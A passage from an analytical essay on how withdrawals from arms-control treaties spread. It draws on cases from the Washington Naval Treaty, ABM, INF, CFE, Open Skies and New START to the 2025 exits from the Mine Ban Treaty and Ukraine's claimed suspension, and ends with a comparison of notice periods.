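In an article that Tabnak reproduces, the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian argues that if Iran left the treaty and went for a weapon, it would invite attack before it had a deterrent and would lose legal and diplomatic protection. North Korea was in a better position in 2003 because it probably had the plutonium already and its artillery could hit Seoul. Iran's enrichment plants are damaged, and its enemies have bombed them twice. *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026), a dispatch from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that President Trump threatened another underground site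 on 31 October.

Iran's friends don't want it to leave the NPT either. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* notes that the Kremlin opposes a withdrawal. Russia and China have defended Iran at the IAEA as a wronged member, which would be much harder if it left. Baghaei says Tehran consults both but decides for itself.

### Closer to a weapon without leaving

A state can react to North Korea, or to anything else, without withdrawing from the NPT. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, all of it produced while Iran was a party to the treaty. The Straits Times describes this as enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in November 2026 that the agency cannot say where Iran's nuclear material is or what has happened to it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* adds that Iran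 now refuses to let inspectors back into the damaged sites until its terms are met and the war has ended for good. Iran's membership would therefore do little to reassure a neighbour deciding whether to arm.

While still a party to the treaty, Syria secretly built a reactor in its eastern desert that could have made plutonium for weapons. Israel destroyed it in 2007, and American intelligence officials said that North Korea had helped to build it. Du Preez and Potter had warned in 2003 that North Korea might sell nuclear material or weapons abroad. North Korea probably did more to spread nuclear weapons by helping another party build a reactor than by setting an example when it left the treaty.

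South Korea's progress has been open and lawful. In 2021 the United States lifted the last limits on the range of South Korean missiles, and South Korea has since tested a submarine-launched ballistic missile. If it gains enrichment and reprocessing plants under safeguards, its breakout time will shrink without its having broken any rule. Seoul has civilian reasons to want both, including securing its fuel supply and managing its growing store of spent fuel, and North Korea's weapons have made it easier for South Korean politicians to ask for them.

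These moves could also shorten the time between a later withdrawal and a bomb. If South Korea had withdrawn in 2003, it would have had to rush to build plants it didn't have. After a decade of civil enrichment, a state could be a few months from a bomb when it gave notice, leaving its neighbours less time to react. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would follow as soon as possible if Iran developed a nuclear weapon. He did not make this conditional on Iran leaving the NPT first.

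## Treaties between rivals: when the other side follows

When one side leaves an arms-control treaty between great powers, its rival loses most of what it was getting in return for accepting limits, whereas most of the NPT's parties lost little when North Korea left.

Rivals have responded to such exits very differently. Russia once renounced another treaty the next day, while in another case NATO governments waited almost four years even to stop sending data. It is often hard to tell whether the exit caused the response, because a government that already wanted to be free of its limits will also blame the state that left first.

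### One notice that ended a treaty for five navies

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped their battleships and aircraft carriers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

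Under Article XXIII, the treaty would last at least until the end of 1936. Any party could end it for all five from then on by giving two years' notice. The parties had to hold a conference within a year of the notice.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. Its navy resented the lower limit, and at talks in London that autumn Japan had asked for the same ceiling as the United States and Britain. Both countries refused because they had to keep fleets in more than one ocean, so equal totals would have made Japan the strongest naval power in the western Pacific. Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported "great rejoicings" at the decision, which senior officers sent by wireless to every squadron commander.

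The United States responded mildly. In the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State, December 29, 1934* (1934), Cordell Hull accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty and expressed "genuine regret". The French response was unusually frank for a government. According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934), the official view in Paris was that France had never been enthusiastic about the treaty and would never have denounced it itself, but now that somebody else had, "so much the better". In the threshold model, France needed at most one other exit before it was content to be out.

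The other parties tried to save some of the limits. The required conference opened in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out in January after again failing to win equality. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that dropped the caps on total tonnage. It kept limits on the size of individual ships and required the parties to tell one another in advance what they would build. It set a 14-inch limit on battleship guns that depended on the other Washington powers agreeing. Japan refused, so the limit stayed at 16 inches. In 1938 the three governments used an escape clause to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not say what it was building.

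Japan was building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. Its navy had begun planning the ship in 1934, before Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, so a slightly better ratio would probably not have kept Japan in. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. Until then, it had also been bound by the 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (reproduced by NavWeaps), in which the parties gave up their right to start replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936.

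The United States and Britain would probably not have ended the treaty in 1934, since they were still trying to keep its limits in force. But they could hardly have kept to those limits for long while Japan built without any, and Britain also had German rearmament to worry about. Japan did not gain from the race that followed, because the old ratio of five to three had restrained the richer United States more. Between 1941 and 1944, the United States commissioned ten new battleships and Japan commissioned two.

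A clause that ends a treaty for everyone when one state leaves protects the other parties from being bound while a rival arms. It also means the treaty lasts only as long as its least committed member stays. In the ten-state example, a single exit would free all ten states whatever their thresholds, including the nine that would have stayed when B's threshold was 2. The 1936 agreement partly made up for this, but the three governments had to negotiate it from scratch without the country they most wanted to restrain.

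### How contagion crossed from the ABM Treaty to START II

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. These limits made it safer to cut offensive missiles, so in the 1980s Moscow linked offensive cuts to limits on defences.

On 13 December 2001, the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President George W. Bush did not accuse Russia of anything. He said the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks" (quoted in Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

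The American exit ended the ABM Treaty for Russia too, and it contributed to the end of START II, a 1993 agreement to cut each side's long-range nuclear warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 and to give up land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The day after the exit, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

When Russia's parliament approved START II in April 2000, the ratification law reserved the right to withdraw if the United States left the ABM Treaty. Russia made this link twenty months before Bush gave notice, rather than inventing it afterward, so the law is good evidence that the American exit influenced Russia's decision to leave START II.

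However, START II had not entered into force when Russia renounced it, and might well never have done so. The US Senate approved the original text in 1996 but never approved the later changes that Russia insisted on. Many Russian politicians also disliked the treaty, because missiles with multiple warheads were a relatively cheap way to keep up with the United States.

Russia's behaviour towards START I, signed in 1991, is more informative because that treaty was in force. When the two sides concluded it, the Soviet Union declared that an American exit from the ABM Treaty could justify leaving START I. Russia did not leave, and START I lasted until it expired in December 2009. President Vladimir Putin called the American decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002, three weeks before the exit took effect, he signed a new treaty with Bush to reduce each side's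 deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Russia responded to the American exit by abandoning only START II, which it could leave with almost no loss.

The exit also had slower effects. The ABM Treaty had barred the two sides from putting missile defences abroad, and by 2007 the United States was planning sites in Poland and the Czech Republic. Putin attacked those plans in the speech where he announced a moratorium on Russia's obligations under a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. In 2018 he presented new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American exit. START II would have banned one of them, a heavy missile called Sarmat that carries multiple warheads. These decisions also had other causes, and it is hard to say how much the 2002 exit contributed to them.

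### The INF Treaty and the matching suspensions of 2019

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to violate the treaty and made its own accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles.

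In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it would suspend its obligations the next day and withdraw in six months. Putin announced a matching suspension on 2 February. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

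Russia followed the United States within a day, but the United States may have been the one responding. It accused Russia of having broken the treaty for years, and NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation in December 2018, though they had to rely partly on American intelligence. If the accusation was right, the American exit did not cause Russia to acquire the missile, and only gave it a reason to stop pretending to observe the ban.

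Russia's suspected violation may not have been the only American motive either. When President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave the treaty, he also cited China, which was not a party and had many of the missiles it banned. Putin had complained in 2007 that other countries, some of them close to Russia, were building such missiles while Russia could not. Their spread made the treaty less attractive to both sides. Still, the United States spent more than four years trying to bring Russia back into compliance before giving notice of withdrawal, so the suspected violation was probably more than an excuse.

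Russia later offered not to deploy such missiles in any region where the United States had not deployed them. NATO rejected the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer felt bound by its pledge, citing American deployments.

### Conventional forces and Open Skies: what the bystanders did

Two treaties together had more than thirty members, however they are counted, so they also show what governments do when the two main rivals quarrel.

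The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 capped the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the next year, so in 1999 the parties signed an adapted version with limits for each country. NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. In July 2007 Russia gave notice that it would suspend its participation in the original treaty, citing NATO's enlargement and the failure to ratify the new version. The suspension began that December, although the treaty allowed only withdrawal, not suspension.

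For almost four years after Russia suspended its participation, NATO members kept sending it data and asking for inspections. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped meeting some of their obligations to Russia, mainly sharing data and accepting inspections, but continued to meet them for the other parties. They could wait that long because their forces were well below the treaty's caps. Russia's suspension had deprived them of information, but the treaty wasn't stopping them from building anything they wanted.

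Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal in June 2023, sixteen months after it invaded Ukraine, and left on 7 November. The same day, the NATO members that were parties announced that they intended to suspend the treaty for as long as necessary. They responded much faster than they had in 2011, even though by 2023 Russia had ignored the limits for sixteen years. The war had changed how governments valued the limits, and it would probably have ended most cooperation under the treaty even if Russia had never given notice. Because the NATO members suspended the treaty instead of withdrawing, they could resume it without ratifying anything again.

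The Treaty on Open Skies let its 34 parties fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites. The United States gave notice in May 2020, citing Russia's restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. It left that November. Several European allies shared the complaint but publicly regretted the exit and stayed in the treaty.

Russia announced in January 2021 that it would begin the procedure for leaving the Open Skies Treaty, after the remaining parties failed to assure it that they would not share flight data with Washington. It then waited to see whether the new American president, Joe Biden, would rejoin, but his administration told Russia in May that the United States would not. Russia gave formal notice in June and left on 18 December 2021, while the other 32 parties stayed in.

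Russia's withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty is probably the clearest case of one rival following another. The American exit took away Russia's right to photograph the United States, while America's allies could still photograph Russia. Russia could have given notice in May 2020 but waited thirteen months, delaying the last step until it knew that the United States would not come back. It may have waited partly to divide the allies, but it had no need to wait if it simply wanted to leave.

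The European parties had less reason to leave. They could still fly over Russia after the United States left, and lost that access only when Russia left too. By then the treaty had lost most of its purpose, but nearly all its members stayed, since it limited no weapons and staying required little of them.

### New START, from suspension to expiry

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. In February 2021 the two governments extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed. Each side notified the other when it moved a nuclear weapon covered by the treaty, and they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications over the treaty's lifetime, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never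 resumed.

In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to keep to the caps. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in kind, withholding first its twice-yearly weapons data and then its notifications. It also promised to keep to the caps as long as Russia did.

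Russia gave further reasons for the suspension. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) describes American missile defence as one of the key problems and accuses Washington of a material breach. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Moscow's older complaint that the United States had exceeded the limits by 101 delivery vehicles because it stopped counting some launchers and bombers it said it had converted.

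Neither complaint explains the timing. Russia signed New START eight years after the United States left the ABM Treaty, and it agreed to the 2021 extension despite having objected to the conversions in 2018. The war in Ukraine was the new factor by 2023, so Putin's statement about the war is more credible as a reason than the older grievances. Those may have been sincere, but they had not been enough to make Russia act.

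In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's caps for at least a year after the treaty ended. Russia says it never received a formal reply. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump wrote that it was "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated" and that experts should work on a better one. The next day, the Kremlin's spokesman dismissed a report of a possible six-month informal arrangement, saying that any extension would have to be formal (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026).

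The main American objection to keeping the limits concerned China, which had never been a party to the treaty. China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Russia wants any wider agreement to cover Britain and France.

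Neither side withdrew from New START, so its end was not a case of one withdrawal prompting another. China's build-up made a two-party limit less valuable to the United States, and would have done so even if Russia had fully complied. Russia's suspension made the treaty easier to give up, since by 2026 the United States could not use inspections to check whether Russia was keeping its promise.

The Russian Foreign Ministry said that both sides were now free to choose their next steps. Experts NPR consulted did not expect an immediate arms race. In August Kommersant reported that the two governments had no dialogue on the subject. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).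 Their statement set out no steps towards limits.

China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement at the summit did not repeat this condition. But Trump said the same day that Chinese officials had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for China halting its build-up. In December, Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that the United States had still not begun negotiations with either China or Russia.

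The United States and Russia still carry out several Cold War measures meant to prevent accidental nuclear war, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. One is an agreement to warn each other before launching certain missiles. These warnings help both sides however many weapons each has, so the end of New START gave neither a reason to stop them.

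### Telling a response from a pretext

| Treaty | First move | Rival's response | Delay | Would the rival have acted anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval | Japan's notice, December 1934 | None needed, because the treaty ended for all | None | Probably not at that time |
| ABM | US exit, June 2002 | Russia renounced START II | 1 day | Quite possibly |
| INF | US suspension and notice, February 2019 | Russia suspended | 1 day | It was already in breach, if the US was right |
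| CFE | Russia's suspension, December 2007 | NATO members withheld data and inspections from Russia | Nearly 4 years | Probably not |
| CFE | Russia's exit, November 2023 | NATO members announced a suspension | Same day | Quite possibly, because of the war |
| Open Skies | US exit, November 2020 | Russia's notice, June 2021 | 7 months | Probably not |
| New START | Russia's suspension, February 2023 | US withheld data, then notifications | Weeks to months | Probably not |

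In these cases, a fast response usually isn't strong evidence of contagion. No government decides overnight to give up an arms-control treaty, so one that responds within a day must have prepared its response beforehand. It may have threatened to leave in order to keep its rival in, or it may have already decided to leave and been waiting for an excuse. The slower responses came from governments that first tried to save the arrangement, as NATO members did after 2007 and Russia did over Open Skies.

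A government's earlier behaviour is a better guide to whether a rival's exit influenced its decision. If it warned that it would leave in response, as Russia did in its START II ratification law, the rival's exit probably mattered. Such a warning is more convincing if carrying it out would harm the government's own interests, and this one would have done Russia little harm. If the government had already built the banned weapon, as the United States says Russia had under the INF Treaty, the rival's exit cannot have been its original reason for doing so. Whether the response is in proportion to the loss also matters. After Russia withheld information under New START, the United States withheld the same kinds of information and kept to the caps while Russia did, as one would expect if it wanted the treaty to recover.

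Many cases are mixed. In 1934, France was already dissatisfied with the naval treaty but would not have ended it alone, so Japan's notice made a difference.

The difference between a response and a pretext matters most to governments trying to save a treaty. If the second state is responding to the first, it may stay if the first is persuaded to return or if something replaces the limits the first had accepted. Russia might well have stayed in Open Skies if Biden had rejoined in early 2021, but it would probably have kept its missiles even if the United States had stayed in the INF Treaty.

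Bystanders are easier to keep in a treaty than rivals are because they depend less on the restraint of the state that left. The European members of Open Skies could stay after both rivals had gone, and NATO members stopped sending CFE data to Russia but continued to exchange it with the other parties. Neither group was giving up a weapon it badly wanted. A bystander has much more reason to leave if it fears one of the rivals and believes the banned weapon would help against it.

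## The landmine ban: five neighbours leave in 2025

The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, binds its parties even if their enemies keep anti-personnel mines. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer these mines, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention*. They must also destroy their stocks, clear mined land and help victims. The ban covers mines that go off when a person steps on or comes near them, but not anti-vehicle mines.

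A party must meet all these obligations even if its enemy has made no such commitment. Russia never joined the treaty, and the five states that left knew that when they joined between 2003 and 2012. Lithuania pointed out in its notice of withdrawal, reproduced in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), that Ukraine's membership had not stopped Russia from using mines extensively on Ukrainian territory.

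In a treaty between rivals, such as Russia and the United States, one side's exit frees it to arm against the other. Latvia's exit from the Mine Ban Treaty gives Lithuania no new reason to feel unsafe, because the two are allies. One neighbour's exit could therefore influence another mainly by making it easier to leave.

### From the joint recommendation to the last exit

Lithuania had already left another humanitarian treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small explosives over an area. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025. Amnesty International's *Finland* (2025) links this exit to Finland's decision to leave the landmine ban, describing both as steps away from decades of progress. But Lithuania's exit could not have led Estonia, Latvia, Finland or Poland to leave the cluster munitions treaty,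 because they had never joined it.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland "unanimously" recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*). Finland's government had been studying an exit since late 2024 and, according to the Baltic Sentinel, took two more weeks to decide.

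Each country then needed its parliament's approval. Latvia's parliament voted 66 to 14 for withdrawal in April (The Baltic Times, *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025), and Poland's lower house voted 413 to 15 (Bereziuk, *Poland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*). The dates in the table come from the United Nations' depositary record, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*.

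| State | Ratified or acceded | Deposited its notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 12 May 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 1 July 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 12 May 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 9 January 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 27 December 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

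### The case for a shared shock

All five states border Russia, and Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also border its ally Belarus. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) dates the five states' doubts about the treaty to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The five states gave similar reasons for leaving. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania cited Russia's war, and Poland cited the conduct of both Russia and Belarus. In its notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland argued that an enemy could exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Finland wrote of a "deteriorated security policy situation" and the need to prepare for a long, large-scale war, but did not name Russia, according to the United Nations' *Finland* (2025). None of the five named another party's exit as a reason for its own.

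Geography is stronger evidence than these stated reasons. Before the exits, the treaty had 166 parties, eight of which have a land border with Russia. Five of those eight left, and a sixth, Ukraine, says it has suspended the treaty. Norway and Belarus remain. None of the other 158 parties has left.

Sweden, Denmark and Germany have stayed in the treaty, although they are close to the states that left and allied with them. None of the three has a land border with Russia. Neighbours copying one another could also produce a regional cluster of withdrawals, but if a nearby ally's example were enough, one would expect at least some interest in leaving from countries like these.

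The 2022 invasion explains the timing less well. The four defence ministers made their recommendation 37 months after it began, and Finland's government followed within a fortnight. Independent reactions to the war would probably have been more spread out. A second shock may explain the timing, since the United States paused military aid to Ukraine for about a week in early March 2025, which gave Russia's neighbours a new reason to doubt American help. The other likely explanation is that the governments coordinated.

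### Leaving as a group

There is good evidence that the five neighbours coordinated their withdrawals. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence said the defence ministers had reached their joint recommendation in "an intense debate", which suggests that at least one of them needed persuading. Latvia's parliament approved the exit on 16 April, but the government, which had planned to leave at the same time as its neighbours, filed its notice only on 27 June, the same day as Estonia and Lithuania. Bereziuk reports that when Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, presented the bill to parliament, he described the initiative as a request from Poland together with its Baltic and Finnish partners.

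The threshold model shows why announcing exits together might matter. Suppose each of four states would leave if at least one other did, but none wants to be first. All four stay, and the treaty looks stable. If they agree to announce their exits together, each can count on the other three, and all four leave. A treaty can therefore lose several members at once even if none would have left alone, provided those members trust each other enough to make a plan.

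When states leave as a group, they also share the criticism. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), from the parties' annual meeting that December, covers all five withdrawals in one short passage of regret. A small country leaving alone would have been the only subject of that passage and of the speeches behind it.

Mines are also more useful to a state if its allies have left the treaty. According to Babel's *Estonia lifts ban on transporting anti-personnel mines*, Estonia allowed anti-personnel mines to cross its territory in October 2026, and the government gave Finland and the American units stationed in Estonia as examples of who might need this. The treaty bans members from assisting others with mines, so such help would have been legally risky if Estonia had stayed. An ally's exit can therefore make it more awkward for a state to stay, even if staying is no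 more dangerous than before.

The war was therefore the main cause of the five exits, because it gave each government its own reason to want mines. Coordination probably affected when they left, and it may have led one or two governments to leave when they would otherwise have waited. The exits were hardly contagion in the strict sense, because the first four governments acted together and Finland was already considering leaving.

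### Norway

Norway, a NATO member that borders Russia, has not given notice that it will leave the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in April 2025 that weakening the ban would reduce the stigma attached to mines and make it easier for fighters elsewhere to use them.

Norway's decision to stay in the treaty shows that a border with Russia does not by itself make a government leave, even when five nearby allies are leaving. It does not show whether those allies left because of contagion or a shared shock, because Norway was exposed to both their withdrawals and the threat from Russia. Norway was also less exposed to that threat, since its land border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. The Baltic states are small enough for an invader to overrun quickly, so they place more value on anything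 that slows an advance.

Leaving would also have been more embarrassing for Norway, because governments concluded the treaty in Oslo in 1997 and Norway has been one of its main supporters ever since. Under the decision rule, Norway had less to lose than Finland by staying in the treaty and more to lose by leaving.

### The clause for states at war

A party to the Mine Ban Treaty may leave for any reason, with no supreme-interests test, as long as it explains that reason to the other parties, the depositary and the Security Council. Withdrawal normally takes effect after six months. But under Article 20, a state that is "engaged in an armed conflict" when the six months end stays bound until the conflict is over.

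The clause exists because governments most want mines during war, when mines also do the most harm. It also means that a state that thinks it may need mines must leave in peacetime, at least six months before it expects to fight. Estonia's six-month notice period ran from June to December 2025. If Russia had attacked in November and the fighting had continued, Estonia would have had to fight the whole war under the ban. All of Russia's worried neighbours faced this pressure at once, which is another reason their exits came close together.

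Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, warns in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that states may decline to join treaties like this one if they fear being unable to leave when facing an enemy that has accepted no limits.

### Ukraine's claim to suspend the treaty

Ukraine was already at war, so a withdrawal would have had no effect until the war ended. It claimed to suspend the treaty instead. On 29 June 2025, two days after the Baltic states filed their notices, its foreign ministry defended a decision to stop carrying out the treaty as "both necessary and proportionate", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* reports that 299 deputies in parliament voted for the suspension, which is to last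 until Russia's aggression stops completely. Ukraine's one-sentence notice, in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), invokes the Vienna Convention without naming an article and dates the suspension from 17 July.

The Mine Ban Treaty has no rule on suspension, so Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) sets out the argument from Ukraine's draft law. Ukraine argued that it had joined the treaty relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It said that it therefore could not have foreseen a war with Russia, and that the invasion removed an essential basis of its consent.

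Human Rights Watch answers that Ukraine could foresee some war, even if not this one, and that a ban applying "under any circumstances" is meant to apply in war. The treaty also forbids reservations, so no party can reserve a right to use mines if attacked. Article 73 of the Vienna Convention leaves the effects of an outbreak of hostilities outside the Convention's rules, so a leading commentary concludes that a state cannot rely on such an outbreak to invoke Article 62.

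Kolb finds Ukraine's case slightly stronger in his analysis for the Lieber Institute. He argues that Article 62 rules out only changes the parties actually foresaw, not every change they could have foreseen. Arguably, Ukraine never foresaw that an invader would use mines against it while the treaty barred Ukraine from using them. Kolb also considers whether a state's right to withdraw includes the lesser step of suspending. If it does, he thinks a suspension would have to meet the same conditions as a withdrawal, so Ukraine would again have to wait until the war ends. Russia's use of mines does not help Ukraine's case either, because Russia never joined the treaty and so cannot breach it.

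A state that invokes Article 62 of the Vienna Convention must notify the other parties and give them time to object, normally at least three months, so even a valid claim would not take effect immediately. Kolb concludes that Ukraine is still bound for now, although he thinks the argument from changed circumstances deserves further study.

The clause for states at war makes that argument hard to accept, because it shows that the drafters foresaw that a party might want to leave during a war and decided not to allow it. Ukraine's reliance on the Budapest Memorandum is also weak. Russia broke its promises in that memorandum when it seized Crimea in 2014, yet Ukraine stayed in the landmine treaty for another eleven years.

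The most direct evidence that the five exits influenced another party is Ukraine's draft law, which cites them as a precedent. Human Rights Watch rejects the comparison because the five states were at peace and used the treaty's own exit procedure. Ukraine's motive came from its own war, and lawyers drafting a bill will cite any precedent that supports it. Still, Ukraine acted only after more than three years of full-scale invasion, just as the five states were leaving. Their exits probably made its decision easier to defend.

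### How the remaining parties responded

The other parties reacted more firmly to Ukraine's suspension than to the five withdrawals. Belgium, Austria and Switzerland sent formal objections to the depositary on 17 October 2025, followed by Norway on 20 October and Colombia in December. Ireland objected to Ukraine directly. France, New Zealand, Australia and Britain sent communications or made statements, but the final report of the December meeting does not class these as objections. Switzerland condemned Russia's war and its use of mines, but held that Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect.

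The December meeting affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and invited Ukraine to keep talking. Ukraine did not attend, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Statement on Compliance* (2025). The decision denied other governments an accepted precedent for suspending the treaty, but the campaign's researchers have since documented new Ukrainian production and use of mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped by drones.

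All five departing states attended the meeting, which recorded its regret and acknowledged that they were exercising their sovereignty. In its speech there, Latvia (2025) thanked the states that had shown understanding and promised to keep paying for mine clearance. The final report records no penalty against any of the five, which would have encouraged any government watching to see how much leaving would hurt.

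The remaining parties worked harder to show that the ban still had support. Japan, Cambodia and Zambia drafted a UN resolution urging states to join, and 159 states backed it on 1 December, according to Cambodianess' *Cambodia Co-Drafts UN Resolution Urging Global Action on Anti-Personnel Mines*. The Marshall Islands and Tonga became parties in 2025, the first new ones since 2017, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict. These states add little military weight, but Lebanon faced the kind of danger that others had given as a reason to leave.

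By late November 2026 the treaty had about 162 parties. The campaign's annual report, published on 24 November, records the same five withdrawals. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* mentions no other state that has left or announced plans to leave. Finland and Poland are preparing to return mines to their arsenals.

Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa* reports that Simone Wisotzki of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt warns other parties could follow the European example if a conflict put them in an equally extreme position. Thailand and Cambodia, both parties, have already faced a less extreme version of that situation, and neither has left. After landmines injured Thai soldiers in 2025, the two governments took their dispute over the incidents to the treaty's compliance committee and the December meeting.

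## What notice periods do

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania remained bound by the Mine Ban Treaty for six months after they gave notice in June 2025. Under the NPT's three-month notice period, they would have left by the end of September. Helfer reviewed the manuals that the United Nations and other bodies publish for treaty drafters and found that advance notice is the most common condition on withdrawal. The required notice period varies widely across the withdrawal clauses of twelve arms-control treaties.

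| Treaty | Clause | Notice period | Who has left under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Article X | 3 months | North Korea (disputed) |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Article XIII | 3 months | Nobody |
| New START (2010) | Article XIV | 3 months | Nobody before it expired |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Article XVI | 90 days | Nobody |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Article XIX | 150 days | Russia |
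| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Article XV | 6 months | United States |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Article XV | 6 months | United States |
| Open Skies (1992) | Article XV | 6 months | United States, Russia |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Article IX | 6 months | Not in force |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Article 20 | 6 months | Five European states |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Article 17 | 12 months | Nobody |
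| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Article XXIII | 2 years | Japan, which ended it for all |

Ten of these twelve notice periods are shorter than the twelve-month minimum that the Vienna Convention sets for treaties without an exit clause.

These notice periods are also short compared with those in treaties on other subjects. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied the exit clauses of 86 agreements. Finke reports that a four-month notice period would fall at the 28th percentile of these, so about seven in ten require at least that much warning. The four treaties at the top of the table require less than four months.

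One would expect arms-control treaties to have longer notice periods than most. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) summarizes the study as finding that longer notice tends to go with an enforcement problem, a temptation to cheat like the one in arms control. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites the same finding from Koremenos's later book. A chapter of that book, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016), treats the notice period as one of the details that stop states from using an exit clause opportunistically.

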